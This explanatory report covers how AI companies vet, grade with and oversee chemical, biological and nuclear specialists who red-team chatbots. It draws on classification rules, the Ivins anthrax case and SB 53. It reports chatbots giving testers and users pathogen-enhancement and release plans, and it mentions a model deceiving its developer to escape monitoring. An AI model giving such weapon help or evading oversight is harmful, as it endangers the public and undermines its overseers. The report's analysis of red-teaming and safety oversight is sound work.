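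The US Department of Energy has a policy for the same problem in published material. Books and websites sometimes contain secrets mixed with false claims, and most readers can't tell which is which. An expert with a clearance can, so the department's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) tells such people not to comment. Commenting includes any activity that would let an uncleared person find the secret or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate.

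Staff may read such material and collect articles on nuclear weapons, but they may not collect only the articles that contain secrets or note in the margin that a passage is accurate. The bulletin also warns against declining to comment on only some questions. An official who denies nine false rumours and says "no comment" to the tenth has confirmed the tenth, so the Department of Energy suggests answering every question on a secret subject with the same refusal.

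The bulletin addresses people who still have access to classified information, but they must still keep it secret after leaving the job. ISOO explains that information stays classified after a newspaper prints it, and that anyone who signed the nondisclosure agreement makes another unauthorised disclosure by confirming that the information is accurate.

A company may hire a former weapons chemist to judge whether a chatbot's answers are accurate. She can do this for most questions, because staff may discuss what they know to be unclassified and confirming a textbook fact reveals nothing new. The difficulty arises only with answers that can't be checked without inside knowledge, which are the ones for which the company most needs her.

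### Ways to mark without telling

One solution is for the company to take every question and its answer from published sources. The chemist then marks whether the chatbot agrees with the paper, which a careful outsider could also do. She has to follow the paper even where she knows it is wrong, because correcting it would reveal the right answer. The company may therefore reward a chatbot for repeating a published mistake. Somebody else should choose the papers, since a former insider might reveal secrets by picking the most accurate ones.

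Harmless stand-ins, such as DeepMind's physics questions or the laboratory tasks at Los Alamos, avoid the secret procedure. But if the chemist says that a stand-in closely matches the real procedure, she tells anyone who knows the stand-in what the real procedure is like. She could instead ask her old laboratory to approve a list of stand-ins without explaining its choices.

She could also submit the questions and marking scheme for official review. The Defense Department asks authors to send short papers at least ten working days before publication and books at least 30 working days before. The CIA aims for 30 days but may take longer for complex work. The officials who sued in *Edgar v. Haines* sometimes waited much longer. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, waited eleven months for a decision on one book. Richard Immerman waited six months, appealed against the cuts, and eventually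 published about 80% of what the reviewers had first removed.

A lawyer named McClanahan told Federal News Network that reviewers have "a great incentive to over redact" and no disincentive. Writers can also get into trouble after a review approves their work. James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, published an article on nuclear weapons policy after an initial review cleared it, and was then told that it contained classified information. He later lost his job, which some saw as retaliation, according to *Energy Dept to Review Classification Standards for Clarity* (Aftergood, 2014).

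Review is therefore most useful for a set of questions that a company will reuse for years. It is far too slow for grades on a new model's answers, particularly if the company wants to release the model next month. A reviewer also can't approve those grades in advance, because nobody has seen the answers yet.

The safest place to grade the most sensitive answers is inside government, where the chemist's successors already have clearances. NNSA gave Anthropic a shareable list of warning signs, but an agency could also return a score. A whole-number score out of 100 has only 101 possible values, so it reveals at most about 6.7 bits on average, compared with up to 100 bits for a hundred separate right-or-wrong marks.

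Even a total score can reveal which answers are right. A perfect score confirms every answer, and a score of 98 shows that nearly all of them are right. A company could also change one answer, resubmit the set and see whether the total was different. The agency should therefore mark each set only once, round the result, and report very high scores only as "above 90". The company would still learn that it had a serious problem, which is what it needs to know before a release.

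### Vil Mirzayanov's two disclosures

Vil Mirzayanov ignored the official channels. He was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed the Soviet Union's nerve agents, and part of his job was to make sure foreign spies couldn't detect traces of its work outside the institute. He found dangerous levels of pollution, and also knew the institute had developed a new family of agents, Novichok, while Moscow was negotiating a treaty to ban chemical weapons.

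Mirzayanov first wrote about the programme in a Moscow newspaper in 1991 and lost his job. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a fuller account, without formulas, in *Moscow News*. The security service arrested him the next month, and prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets. To prove the charge, they needed experts to say that the article had disclosed real secrets. Like the American government in 1979, they confirmed the information by taking legal action over it. They dropped the case in 1994, and Mirzayanov later moved to the United States.

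Mirzayanov was right to publish, despite the argument that Snepp lost to, which is that an insider with a grievance may be wrong about what is harmless. Mirzayanov relied on his own judgement, but he revealed that a programme existed, not how to copy it, and other governments were about to sign a treaty with the country that was hiding it. No official reviewer would have approved the article, because the reviewers worked for the state keeping the secret.

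Vil Mirzayanov's second disclosure is much harder to defend. In 2008 he published a memoir, *State Secrets*, that included chemical structures of Novichok agents. The argument for publishing them is that the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals didn't include them, and doctors and detection laboratories can't prepare for a substance they have never heard of, so secrecy mainly protected the government that had made the weapons. Knowing a structure is also not enough to make a usable weapon, which takes skill, equipment and materials.

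A published chemical structure gives a capable chemist a starting point, and nobody can withdraw it. Mirzayanov could have sent the details privately to the OPCW and to governments with defence laboratories. He might have answered that governments already knew and preferred not to discuss it. In a 2009 cable, later published by WikiLeaks, the State Department told American diplomats to avoid substantive discussion of his book. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers reported that they had too little information to say whether the agents existed.

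The publication achieved less than its defenders might have hoped. The treaty's members added Novichok agents to its strictest list only in 2019, after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Russian officials denied responsibility and pointed out that the formulas were available in a book. The evidence against Russia didn't depend on the formulas being secret, but the book gave Russian officials an excuse.

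An AI company should make the same distinction. A specialist who believes that a government is hiding a weapons programme may have good reason to say so publicly, but she has no comparable reason to put the chemistry into a company's test files, where it would not inform voters or diplomats and might help someone who stole the files.

### Declaring past programmes

Governments can be open about their past weapons programmes without giving an attacker instructions. A declaration can name a site, its purpose and the years it operated. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their weapons and any factories that have produced them since 1946. Since 1991, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have had a form for reporting past offensive programmes, which Russia used in 1992 to acknowledge the Soviet one.

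Much of this openness is between governments. The OPCW circulates declarations to all member states, but each state decides how secret its own should be, and OPCW policy lists declarations as an example at all three of its classification levels. The policy forbids states to use confidentiality to conceal a violation, but that rule didn't help with Novichok because Russia never declared it.

When a government declares a weapons programme, the people who worked on it are still bound by their secrecy agreements. The declaration makes it easier for them to admit their involvement, though many may still prefer not to. Work on the American biological weapons programme was legal at the time, but a retired scientist may not want to explain that to neighbours or grandchildren. Soviet scientists often had civilian cover stories, and some built later careers on them.

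It is hard to count the people who keep quiet because of stigma. Researchers have interviewed veterans of both programmes, so some do talk. But stigma probably makes AI companies less likely to hear from people who worked on offence than from those who worked on defence, who can describe their careers with pride. A government could help by writing to its veterans to confirm that their work was lawful and list the subjects they may discuss.

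### What can go on a CV

Applicants can usually describe past weapons work in general terms. Their employer, job title, dates, degree and broad field are rarely secret, and a recruiter can learn a good deal from a description such as "twelve years in chemical defence, including protective equipment". Applicants should leave out the names of restricted projects, specific results and the weak points of equipment. Someone whose employer was secret may need agreed wording to describe the job.

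American intelligence agencies generally expect former staff to submit a CV for review if it mentions their work. If the material names present or former Department of Energy staff or contractors, the department's *DOE-IN Prepublication Review Process* asks for their written approval, so a former employee of its intelligence office should speak early to any former colleagues she plans to name as referees.

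A former OPCW inspector can say that she held the job, but she should be careful about listing the places she inspected, because the OPCW may classify inspection plans, including travel arrangements, at the middle of its three levels. A nuclear scientist can normally say that she worked with plutonium at Los Alamos, because under the Code of Federal Regulations the mere presence of a material at a named Energy Department site is presumed not to be secret. She normally can't say what she learned about the plutonium there.

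People who once held a security clearance can generally mention it to an employer who has a reason to ask, but British security advice discourages them from advertising it online, where foreign intelligence services look for people to approach.

The quality of an applicant's work is the hardest thing to show on a CV, since the best of it may be in classified reports. An interviewer who asks for the contents of those reports is asking the applicant to break the law, and should worry about anyone who reveals them. It would be better to give the applicant a plausible but wrong answer about an ordinary laboratory problem, such as why a bottle of Tris changed pH overnight, and ask her to find the mistake.

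## Vetting people who hold dangerous knowledge: the anthrax letters and AI company practice

An interview can show whether a weapons specialist knows her subject, but an employer also has to decide whether to trust her with dangerous material. The anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI traced to a US government researcher, strongly influenced the American rules for making that decision in biology.

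### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died. Investigators spent more than 600,000 hours on the case and looked into over 1,000 suspects. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) names Bruce Ivins as the sole culprit. Ivins had worked on anthrax and its vaccines for more than 20 years at the Army's biodefence institute in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence.

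Ivins was one of the country's leading anthrax experts, and the FBI had relied on his cooperation. He gave the FBI samples from his collection and attended a meeting of researchers assisting the investigation. The Department of Justice later concluded that one of his samples was misleading, perhaps deliberately. An AI company takes a similar risk when it asks a specialist whether a model's answer is dangerous, because hardly anyone else there can tell whether she is being honest.

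Before the FBI suspected Ivins, it had spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill. He had worked at the same institute and had access to the same strain of anthrax, but investigators cleared him because he did not have access to the particular batch they eventually identified as the source. He had seemed suspicious partly because he appeared to know how to carry out such an attack. The Department of Justice concedes that people in biodefence often wrote scenarios of this kind for training exercises. An AI red team's threat models would look just as suspicious to an investigator who didn't know why the team had written them.

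### The signs that screeners missed

In 2009 a federal judge authorised a panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, to study Ivins's sealed medical records and draw lessons from them. The panel reported in March 2011 that he already had a long history of psychological disturbance when the institute hired him in 1980, according to CBS News' *Panel*. That history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance and kept him away from anthrax if anyone had known about it.

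Ivins left this history off his annual medical forms, but he did name a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he was hired. The background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. Ivins had also signed several waivers of his medical privacy. According to Good Morning America, the panel concluded that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record".

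In his final months at the institute, many of his colleagues saw him decline physically and emotionally but didn't report it. He once had a black eye from a drunken fall.

The Army granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three months after the FBI took away his anthrax samples. This was an odd time to approve him, even though the FBI had not yet matched his flask to the letters and he was one of many people under examination. The Army did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009, the year after his death.

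The panel recommended that the military require everyone who seeks a clearance to sign a privacy waiver, and that investigators learn to follow up signs of mental illness. Its members had the advantage of hindsight, because they knew what the FBI believed Ivins had done and were reading records chosen because they were about him. About one in five American adults has a mental illness each year, and very few of them harm anybody. None of the panel's members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

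Threats are better evidence of danger than a diagnosis. The Department of Justice cites a therapist who told a court in 2008 that Ivins had a history of homicidal threats and had plotted revenge as far back as 2000. But he had revealed this to the people treating him, and an employer would normally have no way to learn of it.

### Doubts about the scientific evidence

The case against Ivins rested partly on genetics. The FBI had found the same rare mutations in the spores from the letters and in a flask of spores that Ivins had created and kept. At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the science and reported in 2011 that the genetic link was weaker than the Department of Justice had stated.

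The committee found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Some of the mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and investigators had not rigorously explored that possibility. The committee also found the evidence that Ivins had submitted a false sample weaker than the department claimed, and saw no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the sender had needed. It did not review the rest of the police work and took no position on his guilt.

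The Army's checks failed to exclude Ivins, whom the rules should have excluded. If he sent the letters, that failure let a murderer keep his access for years. If he didn't, his warning signs did not predict the attacks, and a better system would have removed an innocent man but not the real sender.

### From the 2009 advice to the 2012 rule

When Ivins died, the United States already checked everyone who worked with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that it controls most tightly. Under laws passed in 2001 and 2002, applicants give the FBI their fingerprints and answer questions about their past, and the FBI searches federal databases for crimes, immigration problems and links to terrorism. Approval lasts five years, but by 2009 the FBI was rechecking names about every six months.

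Officials then considered requiring a personnel reliability programme in every laboratory that held select agents. Such programmes began in nuclear and chemical weapons work, and they keep checking whether people are still fit to be near the material. They can include medical and psychological examinations, random drug tests, credit checks and polygraphs, and can require people to report their own problems and those of colleagues.

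The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended against a national programme in May 2009. In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the board said it had found very little evidence that the extra tests could identify a dangerous insider. It feared that the burden would drive good scientists out of the field or the country, and warned that isolating these researchers from other scientists might make an insider attack more likely.

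The board argued that even perfect laboratory security would remove only part of the risk. A nuclear laboratory can count its plutonium, but a biologist can grow a large culture from a tiny sample, and most dangerous microbes also exist in nature. Security has the same limits with dangerous knowledge, because people can copy it without anything going missing and a specialist already has it when she starts work.

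The board was less convincing when it argued that laboratories were already screening out unsuitable people because fewer than 1% of applicants failed the existing FBI check. The low failure rate could equally mean that the check rarely detects unsuitable people. For example, it bars people whom an authority has formally declared mentally unfit or committed to an institution, but not those who see a psychiatrist by choice.

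The board had received no briefing on how the Army vetted Ivins, and it finished its work almost two years before the panel of psychiatrists reported. The panel's findings partly support the board's advice. Screeners had failed to use information they already had, and another test would not have fixed that. The board favoured attentive managers and a sense of shared responsibility among staff, which might have led one of Ivins's colleagues to speak up.

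The government chose a compromise in July 2010, when President Obama signed an order on the handling of dangerous agents. The White House's *Executive Order 13546* (2010) told officials to identify the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm, now known as Tier 1. NSABB had recommended sorting the list by risk in this way. The order set up a panel of federal experts to recommend checks on staff, but did not impose any itself. It called for final rules within 27 months.

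The US health department (HHS) published its rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, in October 2012, a few days after that deadline. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must now assess people before giving them access and keep assessing them afterwards. Each laboratory writes its own procedure. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* mentions criminal, work and education history as things to consider before granting access. The continuing checks must include reports by staff on themselves and on each other.

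### What a private company may check

These rules apply to an AI company only if it keeps the pathogens. A threat model for an anthrax attack, however dangerous, is not a select agent, so the company decides for itself whom to trust with it.

Companies usually pay an outside agency to check an applicant's background. The agency confirms her identity, degrees and previous jobs, searches court records for convictions, and sometimes looks at her credit history. She must agree to this in writing, and the company must show her the report before rejecting her because of what it contains. Such checks are good at catching false doctorates, but Ivins would probably have passed because his doctorate was real and he had spent two decades in the same job.

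American employment law makes it hard for a company to go much further. The table compares the FBI's check on people who handle select agents, as NSABB described it in 2009, with what a private employer in California can do.

| Subject | FBI check for select agents | Private AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | A conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison bars access | Can generally ask only after a conditional offer, and must weigh each case |
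| Mental health | Bars people formally declared unfit or committed to an institution | No medical questions before an offer, and narrow limits afterwards |
| Nationality | Bars citizens of countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents | Generally can't reject people for their national origin |
| Links to terrorism or foreign spies | Searches federal databases | Has no general right to search them |
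| Polygraph | Not included, though some federal laboratories add one | Generally illegal |

The polygraph ban comes from a 1988 law that generally prevents private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or staff, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). The law exempts government employers, and also tests that the federal government gives to some private individuals in national security work, according to Boston University's *Polygraph Protection Act*. A federal agency might therefore be able to test a company's chemist if she worked on a national security project, but the company couldn't test her itself.

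Medical questions are the biggest gap, given what happened with Ivins. After making a conditional offer, a company may ask about an applicant's health if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. It can't withdraw the offer because of a diagnosis unless the condition would stop her from doing the job safely. Once she has started work, the company needs a job-related reason to ask about her health. A company that followed the panel's advice and made every specialist give up her medical privacy would have trouble defending that requirement in court.

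These limits exist for good reasons. Most people with a psychiatric history or an old conviction are trustworthy, but employers used to turn them away routinely. The limits on using national origin also protect the company. If a firm worried about Chinese espionage stopped hiring people born in China, it would lose many excellent engineers and still be vulnerable to a spy with an American passport. Export controls depend on citizenship and residence, not on where a person's family came from.

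The Federal Select Agent Program notes that the suitability rules don't override employment or privacy law, even for laboratories with Tier 1 agents.

### Why a company can't simply get clearances

A security clearance would solve part of the problem, because government investigators may ask about mental health, debts and foreign contacts. Unlike AISI, a private American company can't simply put its staff through government vetting, and individuals can't apply on their own.

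The company first needs a government customer with classified work for it. The government must then approve the company, including its senior managers and any foreign owners. Until it has that approval, the company cannot put forward the employees who need access for the work.

AI companies with defence contracts can obtain security clearances for some staff, but a chemist who tests a commercial chatbot with questions from published papers does not need classified information.

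A clearance would also not quite fit the purpose, because investigators look mainly for reasons why someone might betray the government's secrets, such as debts, divided loyalties or a hidden affair. These overlap with the reasons why someone might misuse a red team's files, but a person who is completely loyal to her country can still be a danger to her colleagues.

### OpenAI's advertisement as an example

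OpenAI's post for a biosafety red-teaming specialist is one of the most sensitive that an AI company has advertised, because the specialist sees both the test questions and the weaknesses they reveal.

OpenAI asks for "excellent judgment when handling sensitive biological information" and for someone resilient enough to deal with disturbing material. Both requirements are sensible, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the advertisement how it would test for either.

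OpenAI says it carries out background checks in accordance with the law and considers applicants with arrest or conviction records as San Francisco, Los Angeles County and California require. For workers in part of Los Angeles County, the company also has to name the duties for which a criminal record might matter. It lists protecting computer hardware, returning that hardware and its data when the job ends, and keeping sensitive information confidential. An accountant at OpenAI would have the same duties, so this is probably standard wording for all staff.

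The advertisement doesn't mention a clearance, a polygraph or any check designed for people with weapons expertise. OpenAI may still do such checks but not publish them, since an impostor could use the description to prepare. But it could tell applicants that the post involves extra checks without listing them, as employers often do for jobs that involve large sums of money. The warning alone might discourage some unsuitable people from applying.

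The specialist can work in San Francisco, in Seattle or remotely from anywhere in the United States. Remote work makes it easier to recruit a retired biodefence scientist who doesn't want to move. But her colleagues may see her only on video calls, and she might open sensitive files at home. OpenAI could require her to do the most sensitive work on site, although the advertisement doesn't mention this.

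### What AI companies do about spies

There is much more public evidence about how AI companies protect themselves from espionage. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The Financial Times described the companies' response in November, and Constantin summarised its findings.

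OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. A retired general who once ran the NSA sits on its board. The company closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps public meeting rooms away from private ones. Meta is at least as strict about the building that houses its most advanced AI research, which even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

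Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, in which they watch the company's own staff. It told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Before its shares went on sale in November, it warned investors that it had been, and expected to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that foreign states or competitors could pressure employees after they joined.

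These measures are worthwhile, but they are designed to stop spies, who want the company's technology for somebody else and often use a false name or act on a foreign government's instructions. Ivins posed a different danger. Suppose a chemist joins under her own name, with a real doctorate, excellent references and no foreign contacts. In her third year her marriage ends, she begins to drink, and she becomes convinced that the company has stolen her work. Identity checks and turnstiles would not detect this change, because she is who she said she was and is still allowed into the building.

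Some of the same tools, such as a system that logs who copies which file, would help against both spies and embittered chemists. Former intelligence officers may also be good at noticing when someone is in trouble, because foreign services look for such people to recruit. But the officers would need someone with scientific knowledge to tell them which files matter. A former CIA officer may think a spreadsheet of corrected answers about virology is much less valuable than the weights of an unreleased model.

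Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may vet their weapons specialists more closely than other staff, but none of them appears to have said so publicly. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the people who read a model's most dangerous answers have passed any extra checks.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known calculation against relying on a test to vet applicants comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the polygraph tests that US nuclear laboratories and other agencies use on their staff. Its example has 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the research supports. The examiner can set the test to catch most of the spies or to avoid accusing innocent people, but not both.

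| How the examiner sets the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, 1,606 people fail and only eight of them, about one in 200, are spies. The employer would have to investigate all 1,606 to find the eight. With the second setting, about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies keep their jobs and now have a test result in their favour.

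Accuracy is a poor guide when nearly everyone is innocent, as it was with Anthropic's nuclear classifier. The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but an employer who tested no one and declared everyone loyal would be right about 99.9% of them.

A questionnaire, a credit check or a psychiatric interview would have the same problem, because spies are so rare. If a test catches eight of the ten spies, an employee who fails it has at least a 50% chance of being a spy only if the test wrongly flags no more than eight of the 9,990 loyal employees. The imagined polygraph wrongly flags 200 times that many.

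An AI company might have 50 specialists with access to its most dangerous material. If one person in 1,000 is a threat, which is only a guess, there is about a 5% chance that the team includes at least one. About eight innocent members would fail at the more sensitive setting. A company that dismissed them would lose people who are extremely hard to replace, when there was probably no dangerous insider on the team.

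A second test can help if it differs from the first. Repeating the same test is less useful, since someone who was nervous the first time will probably be nervous again. Doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council pointed out that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. It advised agencies that use the polygraph to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for punishment.

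The Ivins case shows another weakness in vetting. He passed a polygraph in 2002 as part of the investigation, so the test did not help investigators at the time. After the FBI began to suspect him, two examiners looked at the charts again and found "classic" signs that he had used tricks to beat the test. They may have been right, because not every examiner in 2002 had learned to spot such tricks. But they reviewed the charts after new information about him had emerged, and people who know that a man is under suspicion tend to see more in his charts.

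The National Research Council thought that polygraphs probably deter some wrongdoing and lead some people to confess, partly because people believe that they work. That belief can also do harm if it makes an employer relax its other precautions. A company that advertises strict vetting to deter its enemies should be careful not to overestimate how well the vetting works.

### Insiders who turn after they join

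Screening before hiring also cannot detect harmful intentions that form later, however good the tests are. Martin and Mercer's *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a study of what AI security can learn from personnel security, reports that most known insiders began to do harm only after joining. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that people accused or convicted in several major US terrorism and espionage cases had passed their screening.

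The evidence covers only insiders who were caught. A well-trained infiltrator may be harder to catch than an employee who becomes angry and careless, so infiltrators may be more common than the known cases suggest. Anthropic's experience with false identities is a reason to keep checking applicants. But most known insiders turned after they were hired, and a company that vets people only before hiring them would not detect that change.

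Martin and Mercer also warn that much of personnel security is based more on custom than on evidence, and that practitioners still lack reliable signs that someone is about to become a threat. An AI company therefore has no proven system to adopt, but it can make problems less likely and easier to raise, and limit the damage any one person could do.

### Support before suspicion

The cheapest measure is a manager who knows the specialist well enough to notice when something is wrong. Many of the people NSABB consulted thought engaged leadership and a responsible culture were the best defence against insider threats. This takes some effort in an AI company, where a specialist may be the only chemist and report to someone who can't follow her work. Her job may also include reading messages from people who want to poison someone, which could wear her down.

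The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories with Tier 1 agents to have staff report their own problems, but staff may have reason to hide them. Ivins filled in a medical form every year, and an honest answer could have ended his career. An AI company could promise that anyone who asks for a break from sensitive work will keep her pay and job, and can return when she is ready. The company would sometimes pay a chemist to do ordinary chemistry for a month, which is a small cost when it already pays her over $200,000 a year.

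Colleagues need similar reassurance, because few people will report a friend if they expect the company to dismiss her the next day. They also need to know that they should report behaviour an employer can lawfully act on, such as threats, drunkenness at work or a sudden interest in somebody else's files. A colleague's diagnosis is private, and the company may have no right to use it. The company should investigate reports quickly and tell the person when it has cleared her, so that she doesn't spend years under suspicion as Hatfill did.

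### Monitoring people who ask dangerous questions for a living

Companies usually look for insider threats by searching their records for unusual behaviour. An accountant who asks a model about nerve agents can trigger an alarm, but the same question from a weapons specialist is harder to flag because asking it is part of her job.

When a company monitors a specialist, it has to compare her activity with her task. If the test plan for the month covers 60 questions about explosives and she asks 200 about a toxin, someone should ask why. She may have a good reason, since red teams are supposed to follow up surprising answers. A second specialist is the best person to judge that reason, and could review a random sample of everybody's conversations so that nobody feels singled out.

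Laboratory records can help prevent an attack only if someone reads them in time. The Department of Justice treated Ivins's hours in the laboratory just before each mailing as evidence against him, but only years after the letters had killed five people.

### Limiting what one person can reach

Restricting access deserves the most effort because it works even when the company has misjudged somebody. It limits what a specialist can learn from the company, though it can't remove what she already knew.

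The most important addition is access to a model with its safeguards removed. Casagrande told the Senate in 2023 that models could help experienced scientists with subjects outside their training. A skilled chemist intent on harm might lack only some biology or a plan for avoiding the police, and an unrestricted model could supply either. She would gain far more than a novice. Anthropic's first outside testers worked without its usual monitoring, but a company can turn off refusals for a test and still record every question. It should also revoke access when the test ends.

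Access also tends to grow by accident. Martin and Mercer describe how employees move to new roles without losing the permissions from their old ones, which security experts call "privilege creep". After three years, a specialist may be able to open every threat model the company has written, although she needs only one. Permissions that expire at the end of each project would prevent this, although the e-mails asking for renewal would be a minor annoyance.

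The company can also keep threat models, test questions and experts' corrections in separate places, and require two people to approve the copying of large amounts of material. This is awkward when one person does several jobs, as Anthropic's policy manager for chemical weapons does. Hiring a second specialist would let the company divide the material between them and give each specialist a colleague who understands the work.

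According to Martin and Mercer, some insiders continue to do harm after they leave, using what they still know or access that nobody has cancelled. OpenAI requires its staff to return their hardware and the data on it. It should also cancel a departing specialist's access to unrestricted models on the day she resigns, even if she stays another month to finish her reports.

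## Outside testers under confidentiality agreements: David Relman and OpenAI's biology bounty

A company has less control over testers who don't work for it, and usually relies on a confidentiality agreement to keep them quiet.

David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who has advised the federal government on biological threats, has a confidentiality agreement with an AI company that hired him to test a chatbot before its release. According to The New York Times, one evening in the summer of 2025 the chatbot told him how to alter a notorious pathogen to resist known treatments, then described a plan for releasing it on a public transport system. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk to clear his head.

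Relman is well qualified to judge the microbiology but less obviously qualified to judge the attack on the transport system. His account is also one expert's reaction to one conversation and doesn't measure uplift. It is still useful because he said the chatbot was answering questions he "hadn't thought to ask it", which a team that scores only the answers to its own prepared questions might never notice.

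The company added some safeguards after his tests, but Relman thought they were insufficient. He may not have seen all its defences, just as Anthropic's first outside testers did not see all of Anthropic's. Nobody outside the company can settle whether the safeguards were sufficient, because Relman could not name the company or the chatbot when the newspaper published his account in April 2026.

### What the contract hid and what Relman hid

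Relman's confidentiality agreement barred him from naming the company or its product. He also asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen and other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. The agreement may have covered the chatbot's answers too. If it did, either the company let him describe them in general terms or he took a legal risk.

An attacker would learn much more from the details that Relman chose to withhold than from the company's name. In the summer of 2025, the name would have shown an attacker which chatbot to try first, but by April 2026 the company had had more than half a year to fix the problem and had quite possibly replaced the model.

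Keeping the name secret also meant that no company had to answer him. A scientist in the Midwest told the newspaper that Google's Deep Research had given him long instructions for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. He named the product but withheld his own name because he feared professional reprisal. A Google spokesperson replied that the company's newest models would no longer answer that request, which other testers can check. Kevin Esvelt also named the chatbots in the transcripts he shared, and their makers disputed the danger.

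### Who might need to know

A finding like Relman's could be useful to at least four groups, and a tester can reach some of them much more easily than others.

| Who learns of it | What that achieves | What it risks | How an outside tester can tell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | It can fix the model | Little, if the company protects the report | Directly, as part of the job |
| Rival developers | They can look for the same flaw | A leak, or an unfair look at an unreleased product | Only through the developer |
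| Government | Officials can press for a fix and prepare for an attack | A leak, or a hasty reaction to a false alarm | Through the developer, or directly if the contract allows it |
| The public | Customers and other scientists can judge the company | Attackers learn what to ask, or which product to try | Through the press, within the limits of the contract |

The developer has to hear testers' findings first because only it can change the model. But it also has commercial reasons to decide that a partial fix is enough. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation of OpenAI. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the company released GPT-5 in 2025, yet OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would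 block health researchers. That concern is legitimate, but nobody outside the company could see how OpenAI weighed it against the danger.

Rival developers need to know because they train their models on similar material, and a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members all signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information voluntarily. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers threats, vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, and "capabilities of concern". These include capabilities related to CBRN weapons, so Relman's finding would probably qualify. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

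Relman couldn't have used this channel himself, because the agreement is between companies. His client would have had to pass the finding on, and he would have had no obvious way to learn whether it did. The Future of Life Institute judged in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that details of how companies use the agreement were unclear. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither the maker of Grok nor any Chinese developer is a member, so a warning sent through the Forum would not reach them.

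Governments also depend mostly on what developers choose to tell them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes that a developer may brief an agency on preliminary red-team findings, and that the two sides agree on what is useful to share. A company can therefore leave out an expert's complaint that its fix was inadequate, or tell the government nothing. The Wall Street Journal reported that over about a year, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that some got step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report any incidents to the authorities, and the law didn't require it to.

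### What California's SB 53 does for a tester

California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, after Relman's tests and before his account appeared. It created two ways for individuals to warn the authorities, but neither suits someone in his position.

Anyone can report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services through a confidential online portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the legal definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mostly requires that harm has already happened. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe to which a model contributed. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this,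 in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A chatbot that gives a tester a dangerous answer meets none of these conditions if no harm follows. The office must review reports from developers, but "may" choose whether to review those from the public.

The law's whistleblower rules cover dangers that haven't yet caused harm. They apply to a "catastrophic risk", one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The listed causes include expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger of this kind. The employee can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate.

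A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors. An earlier version of the bill protected them, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists their removal among the changes lawmakers made to address opposition. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law also leaves out consultants and external auditors.

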